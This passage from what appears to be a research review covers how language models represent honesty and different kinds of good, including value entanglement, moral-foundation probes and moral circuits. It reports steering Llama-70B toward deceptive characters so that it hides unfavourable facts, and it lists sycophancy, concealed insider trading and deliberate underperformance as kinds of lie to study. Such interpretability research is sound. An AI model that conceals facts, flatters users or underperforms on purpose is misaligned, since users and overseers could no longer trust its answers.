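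Al Zami and colleagues tested honesty more directly, using 27 scenarios that gave Llama-70B an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. Pushing the model along the role-play direction, towards the deceptive characters, lowered its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random directions had no such effect, and the direction of an ordinary deception probe had little or none. But the push also made the model take on the manner of the deceptive characters, which may be why it disclosed less. Only one AI model scored the answers. All the scenarios involved concealing a fact, so the result doesn't show that the direction controls other kinds of lying.

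### How to test for a general honesty direction

To show that a model uses one honesty direction, researchers would need to find the direction using some kinds of lie and then use it to change the model's behaviour on another kind. They could collect sycophantic answers, false denials of knowledge, concealed insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lies told on instruction. For each kind, they would compute a direction from the other four, use it to steer the model towards honesty in situations of that kind, and count how often the model gave the answer it gives without pressure.

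If the direction were only a sum of unrelated ones, it would do little for the kind left out. A direction that the model uses for honesty in general should work nearly as well on that kind as a direction computed from it alone. It should also work better than random directions that disturb the model equally on unrelated text, the control that Sadeghi and Becker used. Pushing the model in the opposite direction should make it lie more often without removing its knowledge of the answers, which researchers could check by asking the same questions when the model has no reason to lie.

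It would still be necessary to separate honesty from truth, which is possible using questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model believes that a river is 900 km long when it is really 700 km, and a user insists on 700. A sycophantic model will agree, which makes its answer true but dishonest. Pushing its activations along an honesty direction should make it say 900, while pushing them along a truth direction should, if anything, make it more likely to say 700.

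## Do models keep different kinds of good apart?

People judge a rescue, a sentence and a watch by different standards. For example, they don't mark down a sentence's grammar because it describes a theft. A network could reliably separate good from bad and still blur the different kinds of good, if everything people praise lay at one end of a single direction and everything they criticise lay at the other. The overall distance between two texts can't distinguish these kinds, because it combines every difference between the texts. The open questions are whether a model has separate directions for different kinds of good and whether its answers keep them separate.

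### Early claims of a moral direction

Between 2019 and 2022, Schramowski and colleagues, among others, reported that one direction in sentence embeddings ran roughly from actions people approve of to ones they disapprove of. Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, made a similar claim about fairness in embeddings based on GPT-3.5.

Fitz added up five differences between the embeddings of opposite phrases, such as "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful", and called the result the fairness direction. Fitz then divided this direction into overlapping intervals, clustered the sentences in each interval, and linked clusters that shared sentences. Fair and unfair sentences formed two nearly separate groups of clusters.

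The method itself creates part of this separation, because stretches at opposite ends of the direction have no sentences in common. The five differences also included "joyous" minus "sad" and being rewarded minus being punished, so the direction may reflect how pleasant a situation is as much as how fair it is. Telling these apart would require sentences about situations that are fair but unpleasant, such as a judge sending a guilty friend to prison.

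### Noble acts in bad grammar

Cho and colleagues varied two kinds of good independently. They took 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The kidney donation sentence ranges from "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Another 68 sentences pair the same actions with an irrelevant object at four price levels. The nurse at the kidney donation wears anything from a $25 Casio to a Patek Philippe.

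People rated the first set of sentences for morality or for grammar, with an average of 41 raters per sentence. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so the morality of an act hardly affected how people judged the grammar. The correlation between people's moral ratings and the objects' prices was also 0.05.

Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave very different results. Its morality ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with its grammar ratings and 0.73 with its price ratings. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.8 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.3 to a sentence about paying for clean water in poor villages, despite a mistake in it ("my retirement saving").

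The influence ran in one direction. Qwen's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and barely changed with grammar or price, while its grammar and price ratings changed with the morality of the act. The table gives correlations for six of the models:

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
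|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues call the effect value entanglement. It was absent in the large closed models and in some open ones, including the fairly small GPT-OSS 20B. Across all the models, parameter count had almost no correlation with the effect's strength (0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests something about their training matters more than size.

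The results for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.4 nano fit poorly with the idea that a model represents good in one general way. In Gemma, morality affected the grammar ratings much more than the price ratings, while the reverse was true in GPT-5.4 nano. If all kinds of good shared one direction, the effects on grammar and price ratings should have appeared together.

### Rare wording, missing knowledge and few actions

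Descriptions of terrible acts and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in ordinary text, so a model might give both low ratings only because they are unexpected. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with the grammar ratings but only −0.15 with the moral ratings. If rare wording were the only link between the grammar and moral ratings, their correlation would be about 0.59 × 0.15 = 0.09, far below the observed 0.46. When the researchers wrote new versions of the sentences and picked a subset in which perplexity was equal at every level of grammar, the correlation was still 0.40.

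Value entanglement might also arise because a model relies on the tone of a sentence when it lacks the information to answer. OLMo's price ratings were almost unrelated to real prices but closely tracked morality. Claude Opus 4.6 evidently had information about the prices of the objects, such as watches and handbags, so it didn't have to rely on tone.

The comparison with people is also weaker for price than for grammar, because nobody asked people to estimate the prices. People might also guess that a wall clock is cheaper if it hangs beside someone selling fake cancer medicine. The results show that the models' ratings differ from shop prices, but not that people would do better.

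Both sets describe the same 17 actions, so the 68 sentences in each are not 68 independent tests of morality. If we average the four versions of each action, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be distinguishable from chance. People and the stronger models showed no link between grammar and morality in these sentences, so the grammar itself is probably balanced. But some other feature of a few actions, such as an unusual topic, could still have influenced the weaker models.

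### Overlap inside the models

Cho and colleagues looked for the same confusion in the representations. They computed a difference of means for each kind of good and projected the test sentences onto it. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the projections onto the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. This was the highest value in any layer, so it overstates the typical overlap. As in the ratings, the effect was asymmetric. At this layer, grammatical errors and morality both affected a sentence's position along the grammatical direction, but errors had no clear effect on its position along the moral direction.

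The results for price are harder to interpret. The correlation was 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17, where sentences about good acts lay towards the cheap end of the price direction. Yet the model rated objects as more valuable when they appeared beside good acts. So the overlap at a given layer does not predict even whether the model will rate an object's value too high or too low.

The researchers used semantic projection on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, building scales from opposite phrases such as "morally virtuous" and "morally wrong", or "well written" and "poorly written". The moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.58 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.04 with a control direction for physical movement. The test sentences' positions on the grammar scale matched people's moral ratings (a correlation of 0.68) much more closely than their grammar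 ratings (0.14).

Some of this was to be expected, because "well written" and "morally virtuous" are both praise, so the two scales share a contrast between praise and criticism. Grammatical errors also matter little when matching texts by meaning, so an embedder built for that task has little on its grammar scale except praise and criticism. The same embedder showed no entanglement between morality and price (−0.06).

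The correlations also appeared in the open models before instruction tuning, though sometimes at a very different strength. Cho and colleagues suspect that they come from ordinary text, where "good" describes deeds, sentences and purchases alike. They suggest a connection with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. If the kinds of bad already lie close together, training on one might bring out the others. The researchers have not yet tested this.

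### Reversing the moral direction

An overlap between directions would matter little if the models did not use them. Cho and colleagues therefore intervened at one layer at a time while the models gave their ratings. Simply removing the moral direction did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so they reversed each representation's position along it:

h′ = h − 2(d · h)d

where h is the representation and d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. With a 1 in place of the 2, the formula would remove the direction.

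In the middle layers, the reversal brought Qwen's grammar ratings closer to people's and raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Results in two other models were similar. This is fairly good evidence that the models use the moral direction when they judge grammar and price. It also counts against ignorance as the explanation, since the model must have had information about prices that its ordinary ratings did not reflect.

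It is surprising that reversing the direction helped, because one would expect a reversal to turn a bias in favour of good acts into a bias against them. Suppose that a grammar rating is the sum of a sentence's real grammaticality and its morality, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. The table shows how well the rating would then track grammaticality:

| Share of the moral influence that passes through the direction | Unchanged | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
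|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Reversing the direction helps only if some of the moral influence comes from outside it, which the reversed part can then cancel. The moral ratings fit this explanation. After the reversal, Qwen's ratings of a separate set of moral scenarios still correlated with people's at 0.68, down from 0.92. If the direction had carried all of the model's information about morality, the correlation would have become negative.

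The intervention left ratings of things like the size of animals largely unchanged, so it did not simply disrupt the model. But these controls only tested the intervention on other tasks and did not test reversing other directions. Reversing as many random directions as there are layers would show how much improvement can come from picking the best layer.

### Six moral foundations

Morality may contain several kinds of good. Moral Foundations Theory began with five foundations, each pairing a virtue with a vice, and psychologists later added a sixth, liberty and oppression. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for a separate direction for each of the six. A language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation. In each pair, one sentence involved the foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure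 and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each foundation on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and compared the probes' directions.

The mean cosine similarity between the six moral directions was 0.26. The same procedure gave 0.013 for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). If each moral direction is a mixture of one shared component and a component of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means the shared component accounts for 26% of its squared length. So the moral directions overlap in this model, but most of each one is specific to its foundation.

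If every concept's direction starts from the same neutral sentences, the directions will look alike even for unrelated concepts. For example, if two concepts are at (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) and the neutral sentences are at (0,0,1), subtracting the neutral point gives (1,0,−1) and (0,1,−1), which have a cosine of 0.5. When Reblitz-Richardson used one shared set of neutral sentences for non-moral concepts, the mean cosine between their directions was 0.53. Giving each sentence its own neutral partner avoids this artificial similarity.

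What the shared component represents is less clear. Each direction runs from neutral to morally loaded, not from bad to good, so the component could indicate that a sentence is about morality without indicating whether anyone behaved well. It could also represent emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal tend to be upsetting. The non-moral set included only one emotional concept, sentiment, so it could not show whether several emotional concepts would overlap in the same way. Reblitz-Richardson names testing this as the main control still to run.

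The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. In a larger OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-of-means directions from a published set of moral scenarios and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. The two directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 and 0.21, whereas directions for different foundations, computed the same way from the original sentences, had a mean cosine of about 0.41. Much of the mismatch may be noise, because there were only five published scenarios per foundation, but these results give little reason to speak of a single care direction.

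Psychologists who use moral foundations theory often divide the foundations into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions within each group were more alike than directions from different groups, by comparing this division with every other way of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten possible splits, so even if the predicted one had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted split never ranked above fourth in OLMo-2 1B. This result doesn't support the grouping, though a weak version of it could still exist.

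All the models came from the OLMo family and had at most 7 billion parameters. In the largest, Reblitz-Richardson also clustered the moral sentences by their representations without using the labels. The clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring at most 0.032 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The probes distinguished the foundations from neutral text, but moral sentences did not group by foundation when compared by overall distance. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah had similar trouble with tweets until they trained the embeddings on moral labels.

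### Morality, norms in general or the word "morally"

A part of a model that affects answers to moral questions may not be specific to morality. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" describes a moral matter, but it also calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested which of these properties matter in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

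The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, so that one phrase is better than the other by a single standard. Comforting versus mocking a crying child is a moral difference, while greeting versus avoiding the host of a party is a difference in etiquette. Other pairs concerned prudence, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and some did not involve anyone's conduct. Five annotators judged the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the annotators mostly agreed. On a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

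The researchers had already located ten attention heads in each model that changed its answers to moral prompts. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words.) To measure a head's effect, they ran the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, then recorded how far the answer moved. They divided each effect by the total for all heads:

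share of head h = |effect of h| / Σ |effects of all heads|

This step matters because nearly every head affects moral prompts more than descriptive ones. Before the correction, 442 of the 512 heads in one small Llama model looked specific to morality.

The ten heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio between the shares was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Even without that word, the heads carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. They were also involved when a phrase only described something good or bad happening to a person, with nobody's conduct at issue. So these heads seem to take part in evaluation quite generally.

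The models' features gave a different answer. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Then they exchanged the last words of the two kinds of prompt. The table shows the average activation of 91 such features in one Llama model:

| Prompts | Original ending | Exchanged ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 ("morally") | 0.007 ("typically") |
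| Neutral | 0.001 (a neutral phrase) | 0.096 ("morally") |

These "moral" features mostly detect the word "morally". They activate on a neutral sentence about the weather if it ends with "morally", but hardly activate on a sentence about cruelty if it ends with "typically".

The models could still tell the standards apart. When Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples and asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models chose the annotators' standard 81% to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested, removing a direction that carried information about the standard weakened the moral preference by 2% to 11% and affected the other preferences less. So the models represent the kind of norm but use it only a little when deciding which version is better. Adding a single direction at the end of the prompt shifted moral, other normative and descriptive judgments alike in all 14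 models.

A model could use the same heads for every judgment and still apply the right standard each time. But a general direction from bad to good could plausibly let the morality of an act affect how the model judges the grammar of the sentence describing it. Liga and colleagues' pairs can't reveal such confusion, because a model that distinguishes good from bad only in a general way would usually pick the better version whatever the standard. Cho and colleagues' sentences are a better test, because they can describe a good act in bad grammar.

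Individual words can also account for much of the separation between kinds of sentences. In *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), directions in 25 language models separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, did nearly as well (0.84 to 0.88) but mostly failed to distinguish whose pain it was. Moral judgment often depends on who did what to whom. "The nurse robbed the thief" and "the thief robbed the nurse" contain the same words, so their static vectors have the same average. A moral direction that gives such sentences similar scores may be tracking little more than unpleasant words.

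### Varying several kinds of good at once

A larger version of Cho and colleagues' experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write 200 actions instead of 17 and vary grammar, the price of an object and emotional tone independently of morality. The set would include sentences about cheerful thieves and miserable rescuers, and pairs of sentences in which two people swap roles. People would rate every sentence on every scale, including price. With 200 actions, chance correlations would mostly stay within ±0.14.

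The researchers should also ask each model to price every object by itself. If morality affected the price ratings only for objects the model priced incorrectly in isolation, the effect would be a form of guessing. If it also affected objects the model priced correctly, moral information would be interfering with price information the model already has.

To test the geometry, researchers could compute a direction for each kind of good from sentences balanced on all the other kinds, then split the moral direction into the part that overlaps with the grammar and price directions and the part that doesn't. If the model uses a general sense of good, removing the overlapping part should make its grammar and price ratings more accurate on new actions, and should improve them more than removing random directions that disturb the model equally. If removing the overlapping part made no difference,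 the overlap would not be causing the mistakes.

A simpler test is to move a model's representations along the moral direction. If the model keeps the kinds of good apart, its moral ratings should change while its ratings of grammar, price and emotional tone stay the same.
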